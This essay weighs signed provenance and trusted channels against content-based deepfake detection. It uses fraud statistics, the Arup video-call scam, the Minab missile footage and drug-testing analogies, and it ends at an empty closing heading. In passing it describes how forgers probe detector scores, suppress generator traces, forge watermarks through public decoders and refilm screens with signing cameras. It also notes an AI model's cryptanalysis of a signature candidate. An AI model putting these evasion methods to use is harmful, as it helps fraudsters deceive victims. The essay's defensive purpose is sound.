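# Trusted channels versus content detection as defences against synthetic deception

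## Two ways to tell whether something is genuine

Channel authentication and content detection are the two main defences against a convincing fake. Channel authentication means checking who issued an item and the route it took to decide whether to trust it. Content detection means examining the item itself to decide whether it is fake. Both are far older than computers. A bank teller relies on the channel when she pays out because she knows the customer, and examines the content when she holds a banknote up to the light.

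A pharmacist can check the route of a pack of blood-pressure tablets by asking which wholesaler delivered it, whether that wholesaler is licensed and, in many countries, whether the serial number on the box matches one in a database. None of this involves opening the box. A laboratory can check the tablets by examining the printing on the foil, weighing a tablet, dissolving it and measuring the active ingredient, without knowing where the pack came from.

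There are also two ways to check a video. Suppose a clerk receives a clip in which the company's finance director asks him to pay a new supplier by the end of the day. He can check the route, by looking at which account sent the clip or ringing the director on the number in the staff directory, or he can study the clip itself. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the bureau's annual account of internet crime, describes online job interviews with faked voices in which the speaker's lips were out of sync with the sound, and coughs or sneezes could be heard but not seen. Software can also look for traces too faint for the eye.

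Checking a channel may take only a phone call. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey report on fraud, quotes a woman who had posted online that her cats were missing. A caller posing as the sheriff's department passed her to a supposed emergency vet, who wanted more than $780 for surgery. The story sounded entirely legitimate to her, but when her husband called the city police, they told him it was a scam.

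Synthetic deception means deceiving people with fabricated or altered text, images, audio, video or identities, now mostly made with AI tools. Nobody has a good measure of how common it is. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) puts losses to all cyber-enabled crime at nearly $21 billion, so the complaints mentioning AI account for about 4%. Gallup, which surveyed 5,173 US adults, estimates that scammers took money from 15.1 million Americans in 2025, and 12% of the scams that respondents described included AI or a deepfake (a fabricated likeness of a real person). Together, those figures suggest roughly 1.8 million victims of AI-related scams, about eighty times the FBI's count. The comparison is rough because the FBI's complaints include harassment and extortion, while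 Gallup's 12% covers scams on anyone in the household.

Both figures also depend on victims noticing the AI, which they are least likely to do with the best fakes. In investment scams, complaints mentioning AI account for $632 million of more than $8 billion lost, and the FBI takes the gap as a sign that many victims do not realise AI was involved. That may be right, but the gap would look the same if most investment fraudsters did not use AI.

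### Signatures, certificates and trust lists

When an item travels as a file, software can check its route. The basic tool is the digital signature, a code made with a secret key that lets anyone check who signed the file and that it has not changed since. The signer's software first computes a hash, a short number that depends on all of the file's contents, so changing even one pixel changes the hash. The signer also has two other numbers, a secret key and a public key, and uses the secret key to turn the hash into a signature.

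A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows the arithmetic. The signer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. Say the file's hash is 4. The signer raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone who receives the file can raise 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and divide by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash. If someone has altered the file on the way, its hash will be a different number, say 5, and the match fails. A forger who wants to sign the altered file needs a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33, and without the secret 7 the obvious method is to try numbers until one works. That takes a minute with 33, but real keys are hundreds of digits long, which makes trial and error hopeless.

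The match shows that whoever holds the secret key signed this exact file, but not whose key it is. A certificate is a small file that links a public key to a name. It is signed by an authenticator, the body that vets members of a channel and issues their credentials. For websites, the authenticator is a certificate authority, a company that does this vetting and signing as its business. Anyone can set up as an authenticator and sign certificates, so the checking tool also needs a trust list, the list of authenticators or signers whose signatures it will accept. A browser maker or a standards body compiles the list, and the tool comes with it.

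To check a file fully, the tool compares hashes, tests the signature against the public key, reads the name on the certificate, tests the authenticator's signature on that certificate, and looks for the authenticator on the trust list. Every step is arithmetic except the last, which depends on somebody's judgement about whom to include on the list.

*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), states that forging a signer's signature is not technically possible. But a fraudster can try to obtain a certificate under a name that looks like the signer's and hope that the keepers of the list miss it. The fraudster can also attack the signer's device. Most computers can stop a thief from copying a secret key, but they offer very little protection against an unauthorised program that uses the key on the device.

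The same method can carry an item's provenance as well as a name. Provenance is the item's recorded origin and history, such as which camera took a picture and what edits followed. Content Credentials, the main open standard for media files, attach a signed record of this kind. Young and colleagues note that a successful check establishes only that the file is unchanged since someone signed the record, so the statements in the record can still be wrong.

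### What a detector's score means

A detector is a test, usually a trained classifier, that scores an item as genuine or fake from its content. To train a classifier, developers give a program many items labelled genuine or fake, and the program adjusts itself until its scores separate the two groups as well as they can. It then gives each new item a score, say between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which an item counts as fake.

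A detector can make two kinds of error at any cut-off. A false positive is a genuine item called fake, and a false negative is a fake item called genuine. Raising the cut-off reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how a detector balances the two errors. It also doesn't show the base rate, the share of fakes among all the items checked, which matters more than most people expect.

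Suppose a platform receives one million uploads, of which 1% are fake, and runs a detector that is right 95% of the time on both real and fake uploads. This accuracy is a generous assumption. Young and colleagues speculate that it could be around 95% when the generator is already known and nobody has altered the file to fool the detector.

| | Flagged as fake | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
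| Fake | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Genuine | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

The detector catches 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 genuine uploads, which is 49,500. Of the 59,000 flags, 9,500 are right, or about 16%. In general, if *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of fakes caught and *f* the share of genuine items wrongly flagged, the proportion of flags that are right is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). With the numbers above, that is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495).

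By the same formula, a detector's flags are more reliable where fakes are common. If half of the files are fake, as may be true of files a fraud team already suspects, 95% of the same detector's flags are right. At a base rate of one in a thousand, fewer than 2% are. To get even half of the flags right at a 1% base rate, the operator needs a false-positive rate of about 1% instead of 5%, while still catching 95% of the fakes. With the original detector at that 1% base rate, only about one in 1,900 unflagged items is fake, compared with one in 100 before screening. So when fakes are rare, the detector is decent at ruling out fakes but poor at identifying them.

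Signatures also have a base-rate problem, though a different one. Suppose that in the same million uploads, one genuine file in fifty carries a valid signature from a known source and no fake does. The check correctly clears 19,800 files. The remaining 980,200 include all 10,000 fakes, so 1.02% of unsigned files are fake, compared with 1% of all uploads. As long as few honest people sign their files, a missing signature is almost no evidence that a file is fake.

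### Origin, integrity and truth

People who ask whether something is "real" may be asking whether it came from the claimed source (origin), whether anyone has altered it since (integrity), or whether what it shows or states is accurate (truth). A signature bears on origin and integrity. Young and colleagues define the authentication of media in terms of a legitimate source, no unauthorised changes and a signer whose identity a checker can verify. Their definition does not include truth, and they say that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer.

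The answers can differ. A government can sign a lie. A newspaper's signed, unedited photograph of a flood can be shared years later as a picture of a different city. Conversely, a health ministry can publish a clip in which an AI-generated voice reads out the correct vaccination dates. A detector would correctly flag the clip as AI-generated, even though it comes from the ministry and everything in it is true.

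Hashes are a poor match for what viewers mean by integrity, because they register any change, including the recompression that a social network applies to every upload, while viewers care only about changes that matter. Phones already touch up pictures with AI, and Young and colleagues expect it to be hard in the near future to tell cosmetic alterations from editorial ones.

A media detector, by contrast, estimates whether software generated or manipulated the file. Young and colleagues describe a trick that exploits this difference. Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph uses an image generator to make a close copy, then runs the copy through a detector. The detector correctly flags the copy as synthetic, and the person presents that result as proof that the original is fake.

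Medicines are easier to check by examination than media, because the properties a patient cares about are in the tablet. If a genuine pack has spent a week in a hot lorry, its serial number will still be valid, but a laboratory will find that the drug has degraded. Someone watching a video usually wants to know whether an event happened, and the event is not in the file.

### An older distinction

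Scholars of testimony, the study of when to believe what others tell us, made much the same distinction before deepfakes existed. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from other people. They distinguish vigilance towards the source (who to believe) from vigilance towards the content (what to believe).

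They also use the philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between meaning something and showing it, with a seashell as the example. If I tell you that I have a seashell in my pocket, your reason for believing it is that I said so, whereas if I show you the shell, your reason is that you have seen it. A person who sets out a logical argument is also partly showing, because she wants her listeners to accept the conclusion on the strength of the premises, whatever they think of her.

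Video used to be close to direct evidence of an event. Realistic fakes make it more like testimony, because viewers who can no longer treat the picture as a trace of the event have to rely on whoever supplied it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a research review, notes that people can do little better than chance at separating real faces from those made by GANs, an older type of image generator, and may even find the synthetic faces more trustworthy. It concludes that realism is not evidence of origin. In a public notice, the FBI similarly warns that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify and advises people to verify a surprising clip through reputable news sources or known official channels.

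Sperber and colleagues set two conditions for a reliable informant: she must know what she is talking about, and she must mean to share it honestly. A digital signature establishes neither. It lets listeners apply the opinion they already have of someone to the right person, so it is of little use to those who have no such opinion. People start forming these opinions early, and three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been accurate before. Spotting a lie from the speaker's behaviour is much harder. Sperber and colleagues cite experiments in which adults failed at it even when the liars were three years old. Those experiments concern faces and gestures, though, and provide little evidence of how well people judge whether a claim is plausible. Judging plausibility is the more useful part of vigilance towards content, and deepfake detectors do not do it.

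### Where watermarks belong

A watermark is a signal placed inside the content itself that a matching decoder can read. An image generator's developer might shift pixel values by amounts too small to see, in a pattern the decoder can detect. Watermarking shares features with both signatures and detection. As with a signature, the maker has to cooperate when the item is made, and a positive reading gives information about where the item came from. As with detection, the checker examines the content and gets a probabilistic answer, with false positives and false negatives, so base rates affect how far a reading can be trusted. The signal can also survive changes that would strip an attached record.

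Unlike a signature's public key, a watermark's decoder can help forgers if it is made public. Young and colleagues warn that attackers can probe a public decoder to work out how the watermark operates and then forge it. If the developer keeps the decoder private, the public cannot check for the watermark.

The two kinds of signal can also disagree. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) examines files that carry both a signed provenance record and a watermark. Software checks each signal separately, so a file can pass as authentic based on its signed record even though its watermark identifies it as AI-generated. The paper calls this an "Authenticated Fake" and shows that checking both signals together reliably exposes the contradiction.

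## The case for trusting channels

On 31 December 2025 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, posted a long essay on Threads about what AI is doing to photographs and video. He expects platforms to get worse at recognising AI content as AI improves, and concludes that "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media" (quoted in Engadget's *Instagram chief*). By fingerprinting he seems to mean signing, since he then suggests that camera makers could sign each image as the camera takes it. He also wants platforms to show more about whoever is posting, so that users can answer questions such as how old an account is and what else its owner has posted (BetaNews, *Adam Mosseri suggests highlighting 'real media' rather than AI content*).

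Researchers had worked on the same idea for years. Young and colleagues at Microsoft call "certifying reality itself" a priority. At the University of California, Irvine, Gene Tsudik, Ardalan Amiri Sani and their collaborators built Vronicle, which records a signed history for videos shot on phones, and then ProvCam, a camera module with signing built in. In UC Irvine's *Defeating Deepfakes at the Source*, Tsudik says the aim is to "forget the arms race" between forgers and detectors.

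All of them have a stake in the idea. Engadget complains that Mosseri is making the problem somebody else's, Microsoft co-founded the coalition behind Content Credentials, and the Irvine team is promoting its own designs. That doesn't make the argument wrong. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Fakes will come to look like the real thing.
2. A signature does not get easier to forge as generators improve.
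3. Authenticating genuine items is a smaller task than finding every fake.
4. People can hold a known source to account.
5. Only positive proof protects real evidence from the charge that it is fake.

If all five hold, defenders should put their effort into channels and treat detectors as a sideline.

### Fakes that look real

Mosseri writes that today's AI images are too slick and the skin in them too smooth, but he expects that to change. One reason to agree is that a detector relies on differences between real and fake files, and developers can train a generator to remove whatever differences the detector uses. If no difference were left, even the best possible detector would do no better than chance.

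The case for trusting channels holds even if fakes are imperfect, as long as they can fool whoever is checking them, and they can already fool an office worker on a video call. Software can still detect statistical traces in some images that fool every human viewer, and nobody has shown that generators will eliminate all such traces. Even a flawless file can contradict outside facts, such as the weather that day or footage from other phones in the crowd.

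### What a signature rests on

A better image generator helps a forger make a better picture, but it doesn't help him find someone else's secret key. A hard mathematical problem protects the key. In the toy RSA scheme, the signer published 33 and 3 and kept 7 secret. A forger who factors 33 into 3 × 11 can subtract one from each factor and multiply the results to get 20. He then looks for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. That number is 7, the secret key, so he can sign anything as the signer. Real RSA keys use the product of two primes of about 300 digits each, and nobody has published a practical way to factor such a product on an ordinary computer.

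AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* objects that cryptography assumes some operations are hard to undo, and that this assumption could be false. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, for example. Confidence in the assumption comes mostly from decades of failed attacks, and AI can now make many more attempts.

An attempt to break the signature scheme HAWK succeeded in July 2026. HAWK's designers built it to withstand quantum computers, and the US standards agency NIST was considering it as a future standard. The public key is, roughly, a scrambled description of a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and the secret key undoes the scrambling. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a symmetry in the grid that experts had missed in two years of review. The symmetry cut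 the expected number of steps to recover a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. The work took 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of computing. According to The Hacker News (2026), the HAWK team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement.

No AI result of 2026 has broken a signature scheme in use. HAWK was only a candidate, and Anthropic states that the attack on it does not carry over to the other candidates. PostQuantum's *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) lists the new post-quantum standards ML-DSA and SLH-DSA among the schemes that attack leaves untouched. Advances on more general problems have not broken a scheme in use either. Factoring can be restated as a satisfiability problem, a type of logic puzzle, so a fast enough method for all such puzzles would break RSA, but nobody has yet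 factored large numbers that way.

Quantum computers are the known threat to today's signatures because they could run a factoring method that Peter Shor published in 1994. Current machines are too small and make too many errors to do this, but Physics World reports new results suggesting that RSA and elliptic-curve schemes, the other common type, could come under threat sooner than many scientists had predicted. This is a particular problem for signed photographs, because a forger who recovers a 2026 key in, say, 2040 could sign a new fake and date it 2026. Archives will therefore need to re-sign or timestamp old files with stronger schemes before the old keys can be recovered.

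Replacement schemes exist, and one of them, SLH-DSA, relies only on a good hash function. In a simpler related scheme, someone signing a single yes or no picks two random secret numbers, one for each answer, and publishes the hash of each. She signs "yes" by revealing the first number, which anyone can hash and compare with the published value. To forge a "no", an attacker has to find a number that produces the other hash. To sign a whole file, she hashes it and uses one such pair for each binary digit of the hash. Signatures could therefore remain secure even if AI could easily solve both factoring and grid problems. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by the developer Simon Willison (2026), thinks this is a very good time for AI to become good at code-breaking, because the world is choosing its new schemes now.

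A more practical attack than breaking the signature scheme is to display a generated video on a good screen and film it with a signing camera. The signature is then valid, and the camera did record what was in front of it. Signing inside the camera, as ProvCam does, stops malicious software on the phone from tampering with the video but does not prevent this attack. Better generators help the forger here, because a more realistic video makes a more convincing recording. The premise that better generators don't help forgers therefore holds for forging signatures, but it is much weaker if people take a camera's signature as proof that the scene was real.

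### How many files need a signature

Honest people have a reason to cooperate with a signing scheme because they want others to recognise their work as genuine, while forgers try to evade detection. Once a camera maker has built signing into a model, every picture that model takes can carry a signature, whereas a detector's developer has to update it for each new generator. Mosseri also expects AI to produce more content than cameras do within a few years, which would leave real media in the minority.

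A missing signature is strong evidence that a file is fake only if people sign nearly all genuine files. Suppose again that 10,000 of a million uploads are fake and that no fake carries a signature. If people sign 90% of the genuine files, 99,000 of them remain unsigned, so an unsigned file is still genuine about ten times out of eleven. People would have to sign roughly 99% of genuine files before an unsigned one was as likely to be fake as not. Google's Pixel 10 and some recent Nikon, Leica and Canon cameras can sign files, and Young and colleagues note that from 2028 a California law will require makers of new cameras and phones sold there to offer signing. The law doesn't require people to use the feature, and it can't help with the billions of pictures already taken.

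Authenticating genuine content is a large task on the open web, but a small one where there are few genuine items and recipients know in advance who should be sending them, as with payment instructions inside a company.

### The video call at Arup

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the company's UK-based chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. He then joined a video conference with deepfakes of the CFO and other colleagues. The South China Morning Post reports that he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week. They totalled HK$200 million, or $25.6 million according to Fortune (2024), which also reports that he was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside.

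The fake was cruder than the size of the loss suggests. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator that does not name the firm, reports that the police believe the fraudsters prerecorded the whole conference using public clips of the executive. There was no real interaction on the call. The fraudster gave his instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by instant message.

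Hong Kong's police advise people to ask a caller to turn their head, or to test the caller with questions. Either might have exposed this call, but neither is likely to stay reliable, because software can now alter a face live. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, says in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025) that he tried this on himself with open-source software and got a result in about 45 minutes, though it was not very convincing.

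Calling back works as well against a perfect deepfake as against a bad one, because the employee doesn't have to judge whether a face or voice is genuine. The World Economic Forum (2025) recommends call-backs to numbers that staff have verified beforehand. If a CFO appears to request a transaction on a video call, the employee hangs up, finds the CFO's number in a directory that existed before the request, and calls it. The fraudster controls the face, the voice and the meeting link, but not where that call goes, so the employee reaches the real CFO, who has never heard of the transaction.

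A call-back gives no protection if the number comes from the suspicious message or if a criminal has taken over the CFO's phone line. A request for secrecy also discourages employees from calling, so a firm needs a fixed rule that no large payment goes out without a call-back, whoever is asking. Greig says the fraudsters compromised none of Arup's systems, so the staff directory and phones were presumably working as usual. Dezeen reports that the employee discovered the scam after raising the matter with headquarters, but by then the money had gone.

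### Sources with something to lose

A known source can be punished for lying. A company can sack its finance director, readers can abandon a newspaper, and a court can award damages against either. Mosseri's questions about accounts rely on the same threat, since someone with ten years of ordinary posts under their own name has a lot to lose by publishing a fake.

But a forger can fake a source's history too. Young and colleagues expect "compositional deepfakes", in which forgers mix real and staged events over time to build a persuasive false past. Criminals can also steal or buy an established account. Even when a source uses its real name, the penalty comes after the harm, and some well-known sources deceive people and face little penalty. Accountability works best where the source will need the same audience again and the audience can find out that it lied. These conditions are more likely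 to hold for a wholesaler than for a stranger who posts a viral clip.

Someone also has to decide which facts about an account to show. The technology writer Om Malik argues on om.co (2026) that Mosseri's plan would turn Instagram into a referee of reality. Mosseri called this an overstatement and repeated the need for credibility signals and industry-wide verification. Malik wasn't persuaded, and he has a point, because whoever picks the signals strongly influences whom users believe.

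### Real evidence that people call fake

In 2019 the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron gave the name "liar's dividend" to the advantage a wrongdoer gains when the public is ready to dismiss real evidence as fake. They pointed out that the dividend grows as people learn about deepfakes. A detector is a poor defence against it, because if the detector finds nothing wrong with a video, the person shown can still claim that the fake was too good to detect. Young and colleagues conclude that a digital signature on the original file is the only trustworthy protection against such claims.

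There is some evidence that dismissing genuine material as fake works. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read or watched reports of political scandals. When the politician dismissed the story as misinformation, support for the politician rose if the report was in text, but the claim did little against video. Those experiments predate today's video generators, so the claim may work better against video now. Tesla's lawyers also tried the tactic in 2023, while defending a lawsuit over a fatal crash. They would not confirm that recorded remarks by Elon Musk were genuine because, they said, he is a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge rejected the argument.

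The Tesla case also counts against the word "only" in the premise. Long before cameras could sign recordings, courts judged whether recordings were genuine by questioning the people who were there and comparing independent recordings. A signature adds to that evidence, but a politician caught on a signed video can still claim that the camera filmed a fake playing on a screen.

Signing could also harm people who don't sign. Young and colleagues expect that as signed media become common, viewers may grow more sceptical of files without a provenance record. They give the example of citizens who film human rights abuses where formal provenance tools are not available. A bystander's unsigned video of a beating would then be easier to dismiss.

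## The case for examining content

The first argument for content detection is that it can be done with only a copy of an item, without the cooperation of whoever made it, which signing requires. A fact-checker who receives a bystander's unsigned video can still study the video itself.

Much of the content people want to check was made by people who were unwilling or unable to sign it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, a generator whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it without adding a watermark or a provenance record. Young and colleagues, who otherwise favour provenance, call detectors the main line of defence when attackers use such models. Old film carries no signature either. Full Fact's *Is a viral clip of JFK disagreeing with Israeli policy real* is about a supposedly unseen clip of President Kennedy criticising Israel's leaders. Siwei Lyu, a media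 forensics researcher at the University at Buffalo, analysed the clip for the fact-checkers and judged it likely to be AI-generated. A screenshot forwarded among relatives has no record of its origin, but the last person to receive it can still run it through a detector.

Detection can also catch a fake inside a trusted channel. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, Hany Farid, a pioneer of digital forensics now at Dartmouth College, describes a fake call to a lawyer working with him on a sensitive case. The call came from Farid's number, in Farid's voice, and was about that case. Anyone who checked only the number would have trusted it. The lawyer eventually became suspicious and exposed the fraud through a better channel, by ringing Farid back, but software that listens for cloned voices might have caught it during the call. Farid's company, GetReal, sells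 such software for video meetings. He expects live fakes to be easier to catch than faked files, because an impostor on a call has to produce the fake in real time while a forger can work on a file all day. That advantage shrinks if the fraudster plays a finished recording into the meeting, as the Hong Kong police believe happened at Arup.

A detector also applies the same test to an anonymous account and a national broadcaster, and nobody has to apply for a certificate or decide who belongs on a trust list. This particularly matters to journalists, because their best evidence often comes from strangers. Poynter (2026), writing about news teams that analysed footage of the killings of Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minnesota, concludes that "every newsroom now needs this capability." Anna Boone, who worked on the analysis at *The Minnesota Star Tribune*, finds it tough that AI images are multiplying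 just as the need for video from the scene grows.

### What examiners look for

Some traces come from the way generators build pictures. Many generators work on a small grid of numbers and enlarge it at the end. The crudest way to enlarge a row of brightness values such as 10, 12, 20, 14 is to repeat each one, which gives 10, 10, 12, 12, 20, 20, 14, 14. Every other difference between neighbouring pixels is then zero, which would hardly ever happen in a photograph of a real scene. Modern generators blend the values, which hides the pattern from the eye, but a fainter regularity can remain. Software looks for it by splitting the image into waves of different fineness, much as an equaliser splits music into bass and treble, and checking whether any are unusually strong. *A Review of Tools and Technologies to Combat Deepfakes* (Erokhin and Komendantova, 2026) warns that forgers can suppress these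 traces with changes too subtle to see.

Other software looks for signs of life. Skin changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat, and a program called FakeCatcher estimates blood flow from those changes in a video of a face. Poor lighting, make-up or a low frame rate can spoil the estimate, and future generators may learn to imitate a pulse.

An older test checks whether an image is physically consistent. A forged photograph from the 2004 US presidential election, which put the candidate John Kerry next to the actress Jane Fonda, helped Farid realise that physics could expose fakes, according to Longreads (2026). To test shadows, the analyst draws a straight line from a point on a shadow through the part of the object that cast it, then does the same for other shadows. In sunlight these lines should meet at a single point, which may lie outside the frame. If the lines from one person's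 shadow miss that point, somebody has probably added the person. Reflections and the parallel edges of buildings follow similar rules. In video, motion can be checked too. Erokhin and Komendantova note that generators still break basic laws of mechanics, although researchers have mostly used these errors to grade the generators and have not yet turned them into a finished forensic tool.

To check a voice, software usually charts the recording's energy at each frequency over time. A classifier then looks for patterns that speech synthesis leaves within a moment or across several. Another method compares the voice with known recordings of the person, which can expose an impostor even if the synthesis is flawless. If there is video, software can also check that the lips match the sound, since a speaker has to close them to say *p*, *b* or *m*. Young and colleagues consider fake audio hard to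 detect because accents, languages and recording quality vary so much.

Detectors of AI-written text often use a language model to measure how surprising each word is, given the words before it. A word with a probability of 1/2 has one bit of surprise, and one with a probability of 1/32 has five. Models tend to choose likely words, so a long passage that averages two bits a word looks more machine-made than one that averages five. This is one of the weaker tests because people who write contracts and form letters also choose likely words. It is even less reliable on short messages, which have few words to average.

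Finally, an examiner can search for an earlier original. In March 2026 a screenshot spread on X that seemed to show the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, with six fingers, and people took it as proof that an AI double had replaced him. Chopra (2026) reports in *What's real anymore?* that one post drew nearly five million views. Thompson (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show Netanyahu With Six Fingers On His Right Hand*, went back to the full video and found five fingers and a shadow on the side of the hand. This test is partly a channel check, because the examiner has to know where the earlier copy came from. Here it came from the Israeli government's press office, which a believer in the cover-up would hardly trust, but anyone can watch the hand move in the video.

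### Classifiers and experts

Software or an expert can run these tests, and the choice greatly affects how far to trust the result. An automatic classifier is fast and cheap. In Drexel University's *How Digital Forensics Can Save us from Deepfakes*, Matthew Stamm, an information forensics specialist, argues for automation because "human investigators can't keep up with the pace" at which people create fakes. Whether a platform can act on a classifier's scores depends on how common fakes are. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reports Farid's estimate that half of the content widely viewed online is fake. If so, a detector's flags would be much more reliable than when fakes are rare. But the estimate is very high and comes from someone who sells detection, and "fake" may cover more than a detector looks for.

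An expert takes longer than a classifier but can give reasons. Farid says he never tells a court that something is fake "because the computer told me so". He names the artefact he looked for and shows that it is there. Experts can also use facts that no classifier has been trained to detect. After the six-finger rumour, people also suspected that a video of Netanyahu in a café was fake. According to PolitiFact, GetReal found no sign of AI in it, while two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results. Ordinary details were more persuasive. The beams and shelves matched a video of the café that its designers had posted in 2025, and the shop's terminal showed a date in 2026. A date in 2024 would have meant the footage was old.

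Both kinds of examination can mislead when done carelessly. In *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, Chowdhury (2026) blames broken AI tools, misapplied forensic techniques and human paranoia for keeping the Netanyahu rumour going. Counting fingers in a low-resolution freeze-frame is a kind of content detection, and millions of people saw the wrong answer it produced.

Sometimes the best person to examine a video is someone who knows the scene. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, October 2026) describes an Iowa Supreme Court ruling on a video of a sexual assault. The police never found the device that recorded it and could not establish its digital history, so the prosecution had no trusted channel to rely on. The victim recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. The court held that this was enough to put the video before a jury.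 It also held that general talk of deepfakes could not keep the video out without evidence that someone had manipulated it. This is a low threshold, since the jury still has to weigh the video, but a rule requiring a record of origin would have excluded it.

### The missile at Minab

On 28 February 2026 a strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. President Trump blamed Iran. On 8 March Mehr, a semi-official Iranian news agency, published a seven-second video of a missile coming down beside the school. Few people outside Iran would have accepted the video on Mehr's word, and a valid digital signature would have proved only that Mehr had issued it, so investigators had to examine the footage itself.

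*Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls’ school* (Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero, 2026) explains how Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, checked the video. The researchers first matched its trees, walls, power poles and cables to satellite images to check the location. They then used the shadows to work out the time of day and compared it with the time of the strikes. Carlos Gonzales, the head of research, describes these as checks that a video is "not from another time or from another location". The researchers looked for signs of AI or editing only after these checks, and they found none.

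The Washington Post's *Video appears to show U.S. Tomahawk hit naval base near Iranian school* (2026) reports a separate examination. Its journalists recognised the sign and gate of a clinic next to the school. Lyu found no AI artefacts. Farid plotted the missile's path and found it straight, which is hard to fake when the camera is moving. Suppose, for illustration, that the missile is 100, 150 and 230 pixels from the left edge in three successive frames, so it seems to speed up. A fixed tower appears at 400, 390 and 410, so the camera was swinging. The missile's distance from the tower is 300, 240 and then 180 pixels, shrinking by a steady 60 per frame. A forger would have to make the missile, the background and the camera shake agree in every frame.

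Eight munitions experts told the newspaper that the missile appeared to be a Tomahawk, and the United States was the only country in the war known to have any. The footage shows a hit on the neighbouring naval base. The conclusion that the same attack struck the school is based on other evidence, including satellite images and the pattern of damage. Still, two independent teams judged the video genuine within days, without having to trust its source.

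This did not end the political argument. *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in July Trump suggested that photographs of US munitions at the school "are AI". Expert examination gives people who want to know the answer a way to find it, but it cannot make an unwilling politician accept it.

### Pills without a supply chain

Drug inspectors face the same choice. Where wholesalers keep poor records and street vendors sell tablets loose, inspectors may have no reliable chain of licences and serial numbers to check, so they test the tablets.

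A handheld spectrometer shines infrared or laser light on a tablet and records how the tablet absorbs or scatters it. Different molecules absorb and scatter light differently, so the device can compare the result with a stored reading from the genuine product, sometimes without opening the blister pack. Simple laboratory kits take longer. The inspector dissolves the tablet and puts a drop of the liquid on a coated plate, next to drops from reference tablets. A solvent then rises up the plate and carries each ingredient to its own height. If the sample's spot stops at the same height as the reference, the right drug is present, and a smaller or fainter spot suggests too low a dose.

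The sensitivity of such a test is the share of bad medicines it catches, and its specificity is the share of good ones it passes. If 100 of 1,000 packs in a market are bad, a device with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 90 bad packs and 45 good ones. Two-thirds of its flags are therefore correct, and a full laboratory has 135 packs to test instead of 1,000. Among the 865 packs that pass, 10 are bad. The screening is useful because bad packs are common and the laboratory can check the flagged ones with a slower, better test.

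Sensitivity depends heavily on the kind of fake. A tablet of pure chalk is much easier to catch than one with 80% of the proper dose. A forger can add a little of the real drug to get past a simple colour test, just as an image forger can smooth away the traces a classifier relies on.

### Detectors age, and people trust their errors

Farid's own experience is a strong argument against detection. Fakes now evade tools he built, according to Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). He has also begun to fail his own tests of telling real from fake, and says "I feel like I'm going blind" in a newspaper profile that PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) summarises. He is still confident in his full analyses.

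Defenders of detection reply that developers can retrain detectors, as antivirus companies update their software, and can design them to look for traces that last. GetReal looks for artefacts that appear across many generators and that it expects to survive resizing and recompression. Retraining also helps against deliberate attacks. Young and colleagues report that in one set of Microsoft experiments, attackers who could not see inside a detector fooled it 41% of the time. After the developers trained it on the attackers' images, the figure fell to 2%. Young and colleagues expect this to stop the less sophisticated attackers, but detectors generally do much worse on generators they were not trained on.

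Improving a detector creates a different problem. Young and colleagues point out that people trust better detectors more, so the fakes that those detectors miss do the most damage. A bank that has seen a detector get 999 files right is likely to accept the thousandth without further checks. The usual answer is to give the tools to forensic experts, who know how detectors fail and can question a result. That works for a court case or a newspaper investigation but is too slow for social media, where Farid reckons that "the whole ballgame's basically over" within 20 minutes.

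Young and colleagues also recommend restricting access to trusted partners, limiting how many files each can submit, and hiding the detector's score. A forger who can see the score can change a few pixels, watch it drop from 0.93 to 0.91, keep the change and try another. If the detector returns only "fake" or "real", the forger can't tell whether a change helped until the verdict flips. But a tool that only trusted partners can use can't help someone who gets a suspicious voice message at home, and choosing those partners still requires an approved list.

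## The case for combining them, or for relying on neither

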